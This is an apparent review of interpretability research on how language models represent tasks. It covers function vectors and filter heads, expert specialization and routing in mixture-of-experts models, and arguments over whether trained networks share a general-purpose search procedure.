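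A better test is to choose the heads using some tasks and examine them on others. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, did this in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ranked the heads on 26 tasks, then replaced the top heads' outputs with averages and measured accuracy on 19 other tasks. Accuracy fell sharply, so the models also use these heads for tasks that weren't used to choose them. Most of the 19 tasks came from the same collection as the first 26 or were variations on it, but four instead required the model to track which attribute belongs to which object.

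Yin and Steinhardt mainly wanted to know whether function-vector heads or induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, are responsible for in-context learning. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score did not overlap, and in the rest the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the two scores are correlated. In most models, the top heads on either score were at around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other, so removing induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors. Removing induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads did about as little harm as removing random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious damage.

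In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads at first, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider whether these heads perform both functions, but find this hard to reconcile with the damage from removing function-vector heads that show little induction behaviour.

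### Adding and subtracting tasks

Yang and colleagues could make a recurrent network perform one task by adding and subtracting the rule inputs of others. Todd and colleagues tried the same with function vectors. They gave GPT-J tasks on lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", where the answer might be the first item, the last item or the capital of either. The vector for "capital of the last country" should then be

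v(last, capital) ≈ v(last, copy) + v(first, capital) − v(first, copy)

They compared this combined vector with one extracted directly from examples of the target task. These figures include queries that the model answered incorrectly when given examples, which the earlier figures excluded.

| Task on the last item in a list | Accuracy with ten examples | Extracted vector, no examples | Combined vector, no examples |
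|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Product to company | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Capitalise | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Present to past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Singular to plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

For capitals and companies, the combined vector worked even better than prompting with examples. Todd and colleagues suggest that choosing a word from the context and transforming it are separate operations, and that different parts of the vector trigger them. If so, "take the last item" would be a component that several tasks reuse. But the combination fails for antonyms and French, and every test replaces "first" with "last", so the evidence covers only one pair of selection rules.

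### What one vector can hold

A function vector seems to be close to a weighted sum of contributions from the individual examples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, extracted a separate vector vᵢ for each example by letting the last token attend only to that example and the query. They then fitted

v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

using the same weights for a whole batch of prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, the fitted vectors had an average cosine of at least 0.925 with the real ones. When inserted into prompts without examples, they had most of the real vectors' effect.

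However, when two thirds of the examples were ambiguous, the heads attended more to the unambiguous ones. "A → A", for instance, is ambiguous because it fits both copying and capitalising, while "a → A" fits only capitalising. The extra attention to unambiguous examples grew when earlier layers could pass information between examples. Wang and colleagues selected the heads separately for each task, so their results show that heads combine examples in a similar way across tasks, but not that the same heads do so for every task.

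Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that a transplanted task vector acts like one example blended from the originals, and that this limits the tasks it can specify. In a simplified transformer, a single example lets the model construct only a rank-one matrix W, which turns every input into a multiple of one fixed vector u. Suppose that the task has to turn x into y and also y into x. Both Wx = y and Wy = x are then multiples of u, so y = cx for some number c. It follows that

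x = Wy = cWx = cy = c²x

so c is 1 or −1. The vector can specify copying (y = x) or negation (y = −x), but no other task that runs in both directions.

They tested this prediction on Llama-7B, using ten examples that mixed both directions, such as "a → A, B → b". The model was always right when it saw the examples, but only 55% accurate with the task vector. With the vector, it usually produced the right letter but couldn't choose the case, although vectors for each direction alone reached 91% and 99%. For translation between English and French, the vector's accuracy was 84% and 70% in the single directions but 35% in the mixed task, where the model reached 54% with the examples. The two exceptions that the theory allows also appeared, with the vector reaching 98% on copying and 73% on antonyms, which the researchers treat as a kind of negation.

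The derivation covers only the simplified transformer, and Llama's layers could do more with one vector than multiply it by a matrix. The theory is still fairly convincing because it predicts both the failures and the exceptions. Dong and colleagues also inserted a different vector at every arrow in a prompt with a few examples, but in Llama-13B this improved accuracy on two-way tasks by only about 1 to 2 percentage points.

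Task vectors also work poorly for counting. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) took task vectors from three Gemma 3 models after 1 to 32 examples. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, the vectors improved with more examples, roughly as the model's own accuracy did. The two exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. On these tasks, even vectors taken after 32 examples recovered less than half of the accuracy the model had with the examples. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which one vector may not capture.

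When a prompt asked for several outputs, each from a different task, a vector usually supported only the first. The model formed a representation of the next task at the comma just before that task's output. Vectors also worked reliably only when taken from the colon immediately before the answer. Transplanting the activity at most other formatting tokens had almost no effect, even though a linear classifier could identify the task from almost any of them once the model had seen an example. Being able to identify a task from a model's activity is therefore poor evidence that the same activity makes the model perform it.

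Vectors may also work better for picking out words than for representing sentence structure. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) tested them on sentences such as "I do not call customer service often". One task was to find the negation word, and another was to identify its scope, the words it applies to ("call customer service often"). On examples that the models could already solve with ten demonstrations, vectors restored accuracy to about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B for finding the negation word, but only to between 0% and 50% for identifying its scope. Some scope tasks required long answers, which may partly explain the lower accuracy.

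Task vectors did better than function vectors on scope. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest this may be because a task vector replaces the hidden state and erases what the model has already computed, while a function vector is only added to the hidden state.

### Instructions and examples

The instruction "Map a country to its capital city" specifies the same task as a list of countries and their capitals. If a model had one representation of the task, both prompts should produce it. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) adapted the function-vector method to test this in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* Since an instruction has no answers to shuffle, they compared each instruction with unrelated text of similar length and probability and with instructions for other tasks.

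Across about 50 datasets, vectors from instructions raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. These vectors came mostly from different heads than vectors from examples did. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had only 4 in common in Llama-3.1-8B and 7 in Llama-3.2-3B. The overlap in the 8B model is still larger than expected by chance, since two random sets of 20 heads would share about 0.4 on average.

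Other results also suggest that the two mechanisms only partly overlap. Adding both vectors usually helped more than adding either one, although in some models adding the same vector twice worked about as well. In most conditions, the heads that mattered for instructions still produced reasonable vectors from prompts with examples, whereas the heads that mattered for examples worked less well with instructions. Davidson and colleagues infer that following instructions relies on heads that have a minor role in learning from examples. They note that their method cannot rule out some other kind of shared representation.

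*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* appears to contradict this, since 73% of the heads it examined were the same for both prompt styles. But it selected heads by the content of their outputs, not by their causal effect. It translated each head's output into vocabulary tokens and selected the head if any of the top ten tokens described the task in at least 10% of the prompts in a given style. One head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, produces "cities" in the capitals task and "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker.

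Some of the agreement follows from this criterion, because the same list of words defines the heads for both styles, so any head that qualifies twice has to write similar words both times. The researchers got better evidence by taking the heads' average activity from prompts with instructions or with examples, scaling it up and inserting it into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Both sources improved accuracy by similar amounts, while activity from a related task, such as naming the country's currency, did not.

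In the transplant experiments, strengthening the heads' output caused more of the later fact-retrieving heads to write the correct answer, and it repaired some prompts that had originally failed. But the heads accounted for anywhere from 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task. A model therefore seems to hold several partial specifications of the same task, only some of which depend on the style of the prompt. The amount of sharing a study finds depends on which kind it selects.

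### Moving a condition from one list to another

Some heads both specify the task and carry out part of it. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-70B lists of items followed by questions such as which one is a fruit. They found that certain heads, which they call filter heads, attend to the items that meet the condition in the question. At the last token, a filter head's query represents the condition, and the keys at earlier positions represent properties of the items.

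A two-dimensional example shows the mechanism. Suppose the keys for "apple", "bus" and "chair" are (4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 0), and the query for "fruit" is (1, 0). Multiplying the query by each key gives scores of 4, 0 and 0. Ignoring a scaling factor, the attention weights are proportional to e⁴, e⁰ and e⁰, so "apple" gets about 96% of the attention. If the query changes to (0, 1), for "vehicle", "bus" gets the 96% instead, while the list and the model's weights stay the same.

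In the real model, Sen Sharma and colleagues saved the heads' queries from a prompt that asked for a fruit, then inserted them into a prompt that asked for a vehicle from a different list. Replacing one head's queries usually didn't change the answer, so they trained a mask to select a set of heads. It selected 79, fewer than 2% of the total. When they replaced these heads' queries, the model gave the highest probability to the fruit in the new list in 86.3% of cases. The same number of function-vector heads had this effect in only 0.2% of cases, so the heads that carry an input–output rule seem to differ from those that carry a condition.

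They ruled out several simpler explanations:

- The queries don't just carry an answer from the first list. When that list contained no fruit, the transplant still worked in about 80% of cases.
- The keys really do represent the items. When the researchers also swapped the keys of the matching item and another item, the model chose the other item in 78% of cases.
- Conditions can be combined. Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" made the model look for either, with a success rate of 65%. In the example above, the sum is (1, 1), which divides nearly all the attention equally between "apple" and "bus".

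The researchers had selected the 79 heads using only types of object, but the same heads scored 83.6% at finding people by profession. They scored lower on the countries of landmarks (57.6%) and people's nationalities (50.4%), and failed almost entirely on rhymes (4.1%). Conditions also transferred well between languages and between different ways of presenting the list.

Filter heads matter much more for some list tasks than for others. The researchers located them separately for each of six tasks, blocked their attention to the prompt, and compared the results with those from doing the same to random heads. The figures include only questions that the intact model answered correctly.

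| Task | Without filter heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Select the matching item | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Select it from multiple-choice options | 0.4% | 100% |
| Select the first match | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Select the last match | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether there is a match | 98.6% | 99.2% |

Heads found on one of the four selection tasks generally worked on the others too, but not on counting. Heads found on counting worked to some extent on selection, so counting may use the same filter along with other, unidentified components. The conditions themselves transferred less easily between tasks than the heads' roles did. Queries from the tasks of selecting the first or last match transferred poorly to other tasks, probably because they also encoded which task to perform.

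### Why a movable condition is stronger evidence than overlap

Moving a condition from one prompt to another has a predictable result, so it tests what the heads do as well as whether they matter. If the model picks the peach from a list after receiving "fruit" from a different prompt, the receiving heads must read the condition in the form that the other prompt produced and apply it to new items. The same heads also work with "vehicle" and "actor", giving the appropriate answer for each. They behave like a programming routine that takes an argument, which would not be expected of two circuits that merely share components.

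Function vectors are weaker evidence of a common routine than filter heads are, because most of the computation happens in later layers that these studies haven't mapped in detail. Todd and colleagues compare the vectors to references that a program uses to call its functions, and functions called this way need not share any code. In filter heads, the comparison between query and keys is itself the operation, and it is the same for every condition.

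However, part of this generality comes from the architecture, since every attention head compares queries with keys. During training, the filter heads had to learn to match the query for "fruit" with the keys of fruits, and the same heads had to do this for many other categories. Earlier layers probably add the information that a peach is a fruit to the item's representation before the filter heads read it.

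The filter is also much simpler than general-purpose search. It selects from items already listed in the prompt in a single step. A search procedure that someone could retarget by changing its goal would also have to generate options, work out where each one leads and compare the results.

A model that has a general routine doesn't always use it. When the question came before the list, transplanting conditions into the prompt had almost no effect. Sen Sharma and colleagues suspected that the model was instead checking each item as it read it and marking the ones that matched. To test this, they replaced the activity at one item with activity from a prompt in which that item was the correct answer, and made sure no other item carried such a mark. They also transplanted activity at the end of the prompt from a run with a different question. When this second transplant was in the early to middle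 layers, the model consistently chose the marked item, even though it met neither condition. When the question came after the list, the marks had little influence. The filter heads still held some information about the condition in question-first prompts, since moving their queries from those prompts to question-last prompts worked in 39.8% of cases. The model therefore has at least two ways of filtering a list, and the order of the question and the list largely determines which one it uses.

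## Specialization of experts in mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models are divided into parts by design, unlike the networks in which researchers had to search for filter heads, circuits and clusters of neurons. In most or all of a model's layers, many small parallel networks called experts replace the single MLP block, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The experts are the obvious place to look for separate parts that handle separate tasks, although designers adopted this structure mainly to save computation. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model that several research groups have studied, has 30.5 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion of them on any one token.

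### How a token reaches its experts

The router is usually a single matrix W with one row per expert. Multiplying a token's hidden state x by this matrix gives a score for each expert, s = Wx. The router chooses the k experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into weights that add up to 1:

gᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sⱼ), with the sum over the chosen experts

The layer's output is then the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs:

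y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts

Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and a token's scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The router chooses experts 1 and 2, with weights of e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.73 and 0.27. If expert 1 outputs (1, 0) and expert 2 outputs (0, 2), the layer outputs (0.73, 0.54). Experts 3 and 4 compute nothing. The next token may have different scores, and every layer has its own router and experts, so even a short text can use most of the model.

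Some models also have shared experts, which process every token. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two in each mixture-of-experts layer, alongside 64 routed experts, of which it uses six per token. In the example, a shared expert that outputs (0.5, 0.5) would change the total to (1.23, 1.04). Shared experts are meant to hold common knowledge so that the routed experts can specialize. Because designers set shared experts to process every token, their use across all tasks is not evidence that training produces general components.

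### Load balancing

Without some correction, routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others undertrained. The usual correction is a load-balancing loss, which training minimises along with the prediction error:

L = n(f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + fₙPₙ)

Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives that expert. With four experts, one expert chosen per token and perfectly even use, every fᵢ and Pᵢ is 0.25, so L is 1.

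Suppose that each of four subjects has its own expert, which gets a probability of 0.7 on that subject, while the other three get 0.1 each. If a batch of training text contains equal amounts of all four subjects, the averages are still 0.25 and L is still 1, so specialization does not increase the loss. If the batch contains only one subject, a single expert receives every token and L rises to 4 × 1 × 0.7 = 2.8. The loss then pushes the router to spread that subject over all four experts.

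Balancing conflicts less with specialization when the loss covers more text at once. *MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos et al., 2026) measured this in small models with one layer of 32 experts, four of them active per token. The models were trained on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, so each token's domain was easy to identify. An expert's specialization was the largest share of its tokens that came from one language. When balancing covered one sequence at a time, more specialized experts were used less evenly. Balancing over more sequences reduced this conflict, and models that combined specialization with even use predicted text better. The choice of balancing method mattered much less than the number of sequences covered.

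The study also tested assigning experts by hand. Reserving four experts for each language and sending every token to its own language's four gave the worst predictions of all. The best arrangement did this only for the half or so of tokens that a classifier could most confidently assign to a language, and let the router place the rest, such as digits, punctuation and names. It beat every learned router in the study. Dividing the experts completely by domain is a poor design, even for data that divides this cleanly.

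Balancing also affects which information the router uses. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026), Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick split each hidden state into a part μ shared by all tokens and a part ξ specific to the token, so the router's scores are Wμ + Wξ. An expert with a higher Wμ has an advantage on every token, so using the experts evenly requires Wμ to be about the same for all of them. Adding the same number to every score changes neither which experts are chosen nor their weights, so the shared part stops affecting the routing.

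The proof uses a simplified loss and assumes small scores, but the predicted pattern did appear in the deeper layers of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model trained with a balancing loss. It did not appear in models balanced by other means. Two tasks could therefore share much of their representation and still go to different experts.

### Three kinds of evidence

The easiest way to study specialization is to count how often the router sends tokens from each subject, language or word class to each expert. Researchers can also examine what an expert writes to the residual stream, for instance by projecting its output onto the vocabulary. They can also block an expert, or steer tokens towards it, and see what changes.

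Routing counts don't determine the results of the other two methods. An expert with a routing weight of 0.7 and an output of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.07, while one with a weight of 0.3 and an output of length 2 contributes a vector of length 0.6. As with MLP blocks, two subjects can share an expert but use different neurons inside it, and other experts may be able to perform the same function.

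### What routing follows

Early reports differed on what determines which experts process a token. In Mistral AI's Mixtral (2024), routing followed syntax more than subject matter. Experts in OLMoE (2024), an open model with 64 experts per layer, reportedly specialized more by domain. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that Mixtral's experts specialized little because its training started from the weights of a model without experts.

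Training on OLMoE's data doesn't guarantee domain experts, though. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a standard mixture-of-experts model on this data and grouped tokens by how the model routed them. The groups included prepositions, proper names and definite articles, and the tokens of a single document were spread across many groups.

Both patterns could arise from the router's simple form. Because its scores are a linear function of the hidden state, two tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores. A hidden state depends mostly on the token itself early in the network, and more on context later. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, for example, the router sent the word "apple" to many of the same experts in everyday text as in code, but the overlap was smaller in later layers. However, the router can still send tokens with very different hidden states to the same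 experts.

Routing can also depend as much on how a text is written as on the problem it solves. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems in three mixture-of-experts models. Two different models' solutions to the same problem shared about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than one model's solutions to different problems did.

Language has a clearer effect, but its size varies between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) found that 56.2% of the experts in a Qwen model had a measurable preference for Hebrew or English, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model.

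### What experts write, and what is inside them

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts specialize in narrow operations rather than broad subjects. They collected the texts on which each expert's weighted output was largest and had a language model describe that expert's role in one sentence. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another continues chemical names after pieces such as "-amine". A few, including one for patents and legal documents, look more like domain experts. To test each description, a second language model used it to distinguish texts that activated the expert from texts that activated other experts. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 out of 1.

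To check the descriptions against the model's predictions, they wrote new sentences in which a given expert should promote a particular word. They tested 30 experts in OLMoE, and the given expert was usually among the eight in its layer that contributed most to that word. On sentences written for other experts, the router didn't choose it in 80% of cases. This is evidence about what experts output, but the researchers calculated the contributions without removing any expert, so it doesn't show that the prediction depends on them.

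They also compared the words each expert promotes with the average for its layer. In late layers, experts differed from the average much more when the vocabulary was divided into 5,000 narrow groups than when it was divided into 10 broad ones. Some gap is expected, because merging groups can hide differences but not create them. Even so, the lower score for broad groups is hard to reconcile with the idea that each expert covers a whole subject.

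A single description may nevertheless leave out much of what an expert does. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) used sparse autoencoder features to predict which experts the router would choose. They sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning and counted the groups that each expert's 20 most predictive features fell into. An expert with one coherent domain would have all 20 in one group, while 20 random features would fall into 16.6 groups on average. The experts averaged 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE.

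Lasy and colleagues conclude that each expert handles a collection of mostly unrelated features. They suggest that this reduces interference because unrelated features rarely occur together, which is also the usual explanation for why neurons exhibit superposition. The two studies may disagree partly because they sample different behaviour. Herbst and colleagues labelled each expert using the texts that produced its strongest outputs, where one function may dominate, while *RouterInterp* looks for everything that helps predict the route.

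Specialization by subject is easier to see among the neurons inside experts than among the experts themselves. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored each neuron in six models by its activity, its output weights and the routing weight of its expert. They then selected the highest-scoring 6.25% of neurons in each layer for domains such as mathematics, medicine and code. The sets selected using two text samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of their neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different domains. Random sets would share about 6%.

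Task format also affected which neurons ranked highest. On average across several cut-offs, multiple-choice and free-response texts on the same content shared 35% of their top neurons, compared with 61% to 67% for two samples in the same format.

Neurons used by only one domain are concentrated in some experts but not confined to them. For a typical domain, 13% to 23% of experts held more than their share of these neurons, and together those experts held 66% to 83% of them. The router also sent those experts more of that domain's text. An expert can therefore favour medicine, for example, while also containing neurons that matter only to code.

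An expert's contents can also change while its importance stays the same. Between successive checkpoints of OLMoE's pretraining, the ranking of experts by importance had a median correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.94 for neurons. The small changes among neurons added up, and the correlation between their rankings at the first and last checkpoints was only 0.34.

### Blocking and steering experts

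Blocking experts for particular languages gives some of the clearest evidence of specialization and shows the limits of routing counts. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, called an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B exclusive to a language if that language accounted for most of the expert's use across the languages compared. They stopped the router from choosing these experts in early, middle or late layers, then tested the model on mathematics problems in the same language.

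| Language | Accuracy with all experts | Early experts blocked | Middle experts blocked | Late experts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 54.8% | 6.8% | 48.0% | 20.4% |
| Bengali | 84.8% | 53.6% | 84.0% | 72.4% |
| German | 88.8% | 85.6% | 90.0% | 90.4% |
| Chinese | 90.0% | 84.4% | 90.0% | 87.6% |
| English | 92.8% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.4% |

Blocking the early Swahili experts lowered accuracy by 48 points in Swahili but by an average of only 1.6 points in the other languages. English and Chinese had the most exclusive experts by routing counts, but blocking the early English ones lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points in English and by an average of 1.5 points in the other languages. The model can therefore solve problems in English without these experts, whereas it relies heavily on the early Swahili experts for problems in Swahili.

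The middle layers had the fewest exclusive experts, and blocking those experts did little harm except in Swahili. Chen and colleagues infer that the middle layers do work shared by all the languages, while early layers handle understanding and late layers keep the output in the right language. This fits the earlier evidence that arithmetic in several languages relies on some of the same neurons.

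Experts are harder to separate by subject than by language. In *EMO*, keeping only the quarter of experts that mattered most to a subject lowered a standard model's scores on tests in that subject by more than 10 percentage points. Keeping only an eighth lowered them by about 15. The selected experts did better than random ones, so they were somewhat related to the subject, but the model's ability evidently depended on much more than those experts.

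Wang, Bhagia and Min then trained a model so that its experts would specialize by subject. For each document, the router averages its probabilities over all the tokens, selects a pool of experts, and sends every token only to experts in that pool. The size of the pool varies at random between documents. The researchers balanced the load over many documents, because balancing it within a few would have conflicted with limiting each document to a pool. Keeping a quarter of the experts lowered the model's score by about 1 point, and keeping an eighth lowered it by about 3. Its groups of tokens corresponded to subjects such as health and US politics. With all experts available, it performed nearly as well as the standard model, scoring 42.8% against 42.4% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 12.0% against 13.9% on school mathematics problems.

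Experts can therefore be usefully divided by subject with little downside, but ordinary training doesn't divide them this way. As in networks trained for clusterability, a structure that looks modular isn't necessarily divided by task.

Researchers have also changed the behaviour of single experts. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained a small language model with 1,024 experts in each of eight layers. Each expert reads one direction and writes one direction, so it is more like a neuron than an expert in Qwen. About 15% of the experts were clear specialists, such as one that promotes "before", "after" and "prior".

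Steering the router towards experts for time words raised the probability of those words by a median of 321% over 44 prompts. Blocking one of these experts lowered the probability of time words by 34%, and blocking an expert for places lowered the probability of place words by 23%. Blocking the experts for numbers and for connectives such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely chose them on the test prompts. Blocking random experts had no effect either, but this is a weak control because the router rarely chose those experts too. Rewriting the output of the place expert is better evidence, since it reduced the probability of place words by 46% and left unrelated prompts unchanged.

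### Better routes that the router misses

A token's route doesn't show which experts would have worked best for it. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) took Qwen3-30B-A3B's correct solutions to mathematics problems. At each token, they replaced the route in one layer with each of 32 alternatives that used the same number of experts, and measured the probability of the next token in the solution.

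Almost any route worked on 79% of tokens. On the hardest 7%, the router's choice in the final layer was the best of the 33 routes in only 0.8% of cases, and the best route raised the probability of the correct token from 40% to 61%.

Those figures understate the router's performance, because the researchers picked the best of 33 routes after seeing the answer, and the best of that many will usually beat a typical one. On the hardest tokens, the router's choice was among the top ten 37% of the time, compared with 30% for a random pick. Its choices therefore seem about average among plausible routes, which is still striking given that its only function is to choose experts.

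Training evaluates only the route the model takes. An expert that the router doesn't choose computes nothing for that token, so the prediction error can't indicate whether it would have helped, and the balancing loss depends only on totals across tokens. Yoon and colleagues retrained only the final layer's router on comparisons between routes, leaving the experts unchanged. Success rates on competition problems shifted in both models they tested.

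An expert's value also depends on which others the router chooses with it. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) compared chosen experts with alternatives that had a similar load. The lower-ranked experts did worse than the alternatives in all 39 cases when the whole route changed, but the chosen expert did better in all 39 when the researchers kept the preceding part of the route fixed.

For the question of reuse, this means that two tasks could go to different experts even if one expert could serve both.

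### Experts that every domain uses

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct claim that some routed experts are general-purpose. They divided MMLU into nine domains, such as mathematics, law and business, and ranked the experts in three models by average routing weight. In each layer, they looked for experts that ranked near the top in over 80% of the domains and varied little in rank. They call these experts a "standing committee".

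In the highlighted layers, each committee had two to five experts and took between 30% and 70.5% of the routing weight. The highest figure came from four of the 64 routed experts in a layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where equal use would give them about 6%. That model already has two shared experts designed to be general, but other general experts still formed. Across the three models, the sets of top experts for any two domains overlapped with an average Jaccard index of about 0.87.

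The strength of this pattern depends on where the researchers measured it. By default, they recorded the routing at the last token of each question. In a multiple-choice test, that token and the task of producing an answer are probably much the same in every domain. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that in its late layers, gpt-oss-20b used nearly identical experts while reading a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon, but different experts for each once it began to write an answer. They suspect that the similarity comes from the fixed opening of the model's answers.

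Measuring at only one position could also explain why such concentration persists despite load balancing. In a 100-token prompt, experts that take 70% of the weight at the last token gain only 0.7% of the prompt's total weight from that token, so the balancing loss would hardly change.

Load balancing can make experts look general. If the balancing loss is computed over only one or two documents at a time, it pushes the router to spread each document's tokens across all the experts, so every domain ends up using every expert. This could explain why an expert serves all domains, but not why a few experts receive most of the routing weight.

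Some evidence suggests that the committees do general work. Their members consistently handled words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" in several domains, while technical terms went to a changing set of other experts. Blocking the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite reduced accuracy on MMLU from 39% to between 3% and 12%, depending on the layer. However, the share of unanswered questions rose from 3% to at least 36%, so much of the drop in accuracy came from the model failing to respond. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare this with blocking other experts that the router uses equally often. They also didn't compare the effect on unrelated abilities, which a specificity test for circuits would require.

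Committee membership also changes with the number of experts the analysis allows. OLMoE normally uses eight experts per token. When the researchers identified its committee again with six, 39% of the original members remained, and fewer than 30% remained with twelve.

Even an expert that matters in every domain may not serve the same function in each. Zhou and colleagues also studied OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and found that different domains shared at most about a quarter of their most important neurons. The two studies used different texts and positions, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but a committee could contain nearly the same experts in law and mathematics while most of the important neurons within those experts differ. Neurons shared by several domains are better candidates for general machinery than whole experts are. The words that committees handle most consistently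 suggest that much of this machinery processes grammar and the form of a question.

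## Whether any search procedure is shared across tasks

Rings that store an angle, attention heads that copy names and attention heads that filter a list are each used in several tasks, but they all do something far simpler than working out how to reach a goal. The argument that a general system would use one search procedure for all its tasks relies mostly on compression.

### The argument from compression

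The alignment researcher johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, describes general-purpose search as a process that takes in any of a fairly broad range of problems or goals and returns a plan. Its key property is that it is retargetable. The path-finding program A*, for example, accepts any start and end point on a map, so a user can send it somewhere new without changing the program. The argument that training will produce such a process has three steps:

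1. Training favours compact policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions.
2. One planner that accepts many goals takes up less room than a separate policy for each goal.
3. A network that has to handle enough different goals will therefore contain such a planner.

Step 1 comes from counting the weight settings that produce a given policy. Suppose a network has ten weights, each with 100 possible values. A policy that requires exact values for four weights leaves six free, so 100⁶ (a trillion) settings produce it. A policy that requires exact values for seven leaves three free, so only 100³ (a million) settings produce it. If training picks more or less at random among the settings that work, it is a million times more likely to find the first, more compact policy.

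For step 2, johnswentworth builds on *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019), which argues that a network doesn't have to store what to do in every situation if it can store how to search for what to do. The paper calls a learned system that searches this way a mesa-optimizer.

Whether a shared planner takes fewer bits than separate policies depends on the number of tasks. As an invented example, suppose each policy takes 1,000 bits, the planner takes 5,000, a model of the environment takes 20,000 and each goal takes another 50. For 10 tasks, the policies take 10,000 bits in total, while the planner, model and goals take 25,500. For 100 tasks, the totals are 100,000 bits for the policies and 30,000 for the planner, model and goals.

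But a network could store the 20,000-bit model once and add a 100-bit rule of thumb for each of the 100 tasks, which also comes to 30,000 bits, without a planner. Most of the saving in this example comes from sharing the model of the environment. As with algorithmic mutual information, the number of bits saved doesn't determine what the shared part is.

Recursion gives a more specific reason to expect a planner. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle might go through Sacramento, and finding the way to Sacramento is a smaller problem of the same kind. A procedure can call itself on the smaller problem only if it is retargetable, meaning that it can take Sacramento as its destination instead of Seattle.

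Efficient search also needs heuristics, but johnswentworth gives two reasons why these might not require separate machinery for each task. First, there are general methods for producing heuristics, such as solving an easier version of a problem first. Ignoring the walls of a maze, for instance, gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which helps in choosing which paths to try. Second, heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, someone with little free time should start by finding a gap in the calendar, whether they are planning a meeting or a holiday.

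In a reply to the post, Thane Ruthenis argues that a general method has an advantage besides compactness, because agents often face new situations in which memorised responses fail.

### Objections to the argument

Ivan Vendrov, also replying to johnswentworth, rejects step 1. Vendrov attributes generalisation to weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly throughout training and so favours a small sum of squared weights rather than a short description. The network with the smallest sum may not have the shortest description. For example, if two neurons carry the same signal, a later neuron can receive it from one of them with a weight of 2, which adds 2² = 4 to the sum, or from both with weights of 1, which adds 1² + 1² = 2. Weight decay therefore favours the duplicate, if we ignore the weights needed to produce the second copy.

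Vendrov also argues that if most weights were free to vary, it should be possible to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice performance dropped sharply beyond a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq answers that the region of solutions would be very large even if only half the directions were free. The free directions may also be combinations of many weights, in which case nobody could use them to shrink the model by deleting weights one at a time. Bushnaq's calculations suggest that networks with fewer and smaller independent features occupy larger regions, which would be a preference for some kind of simplicity, though not exactly for short descriptions.

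The experiments on small networks don't settle whether any search procedure is shared across tasks. Recurrent networks shared motifs even when they had spare capacity, but feedforward networks learned addition twice instead of reusing one circuit for it.

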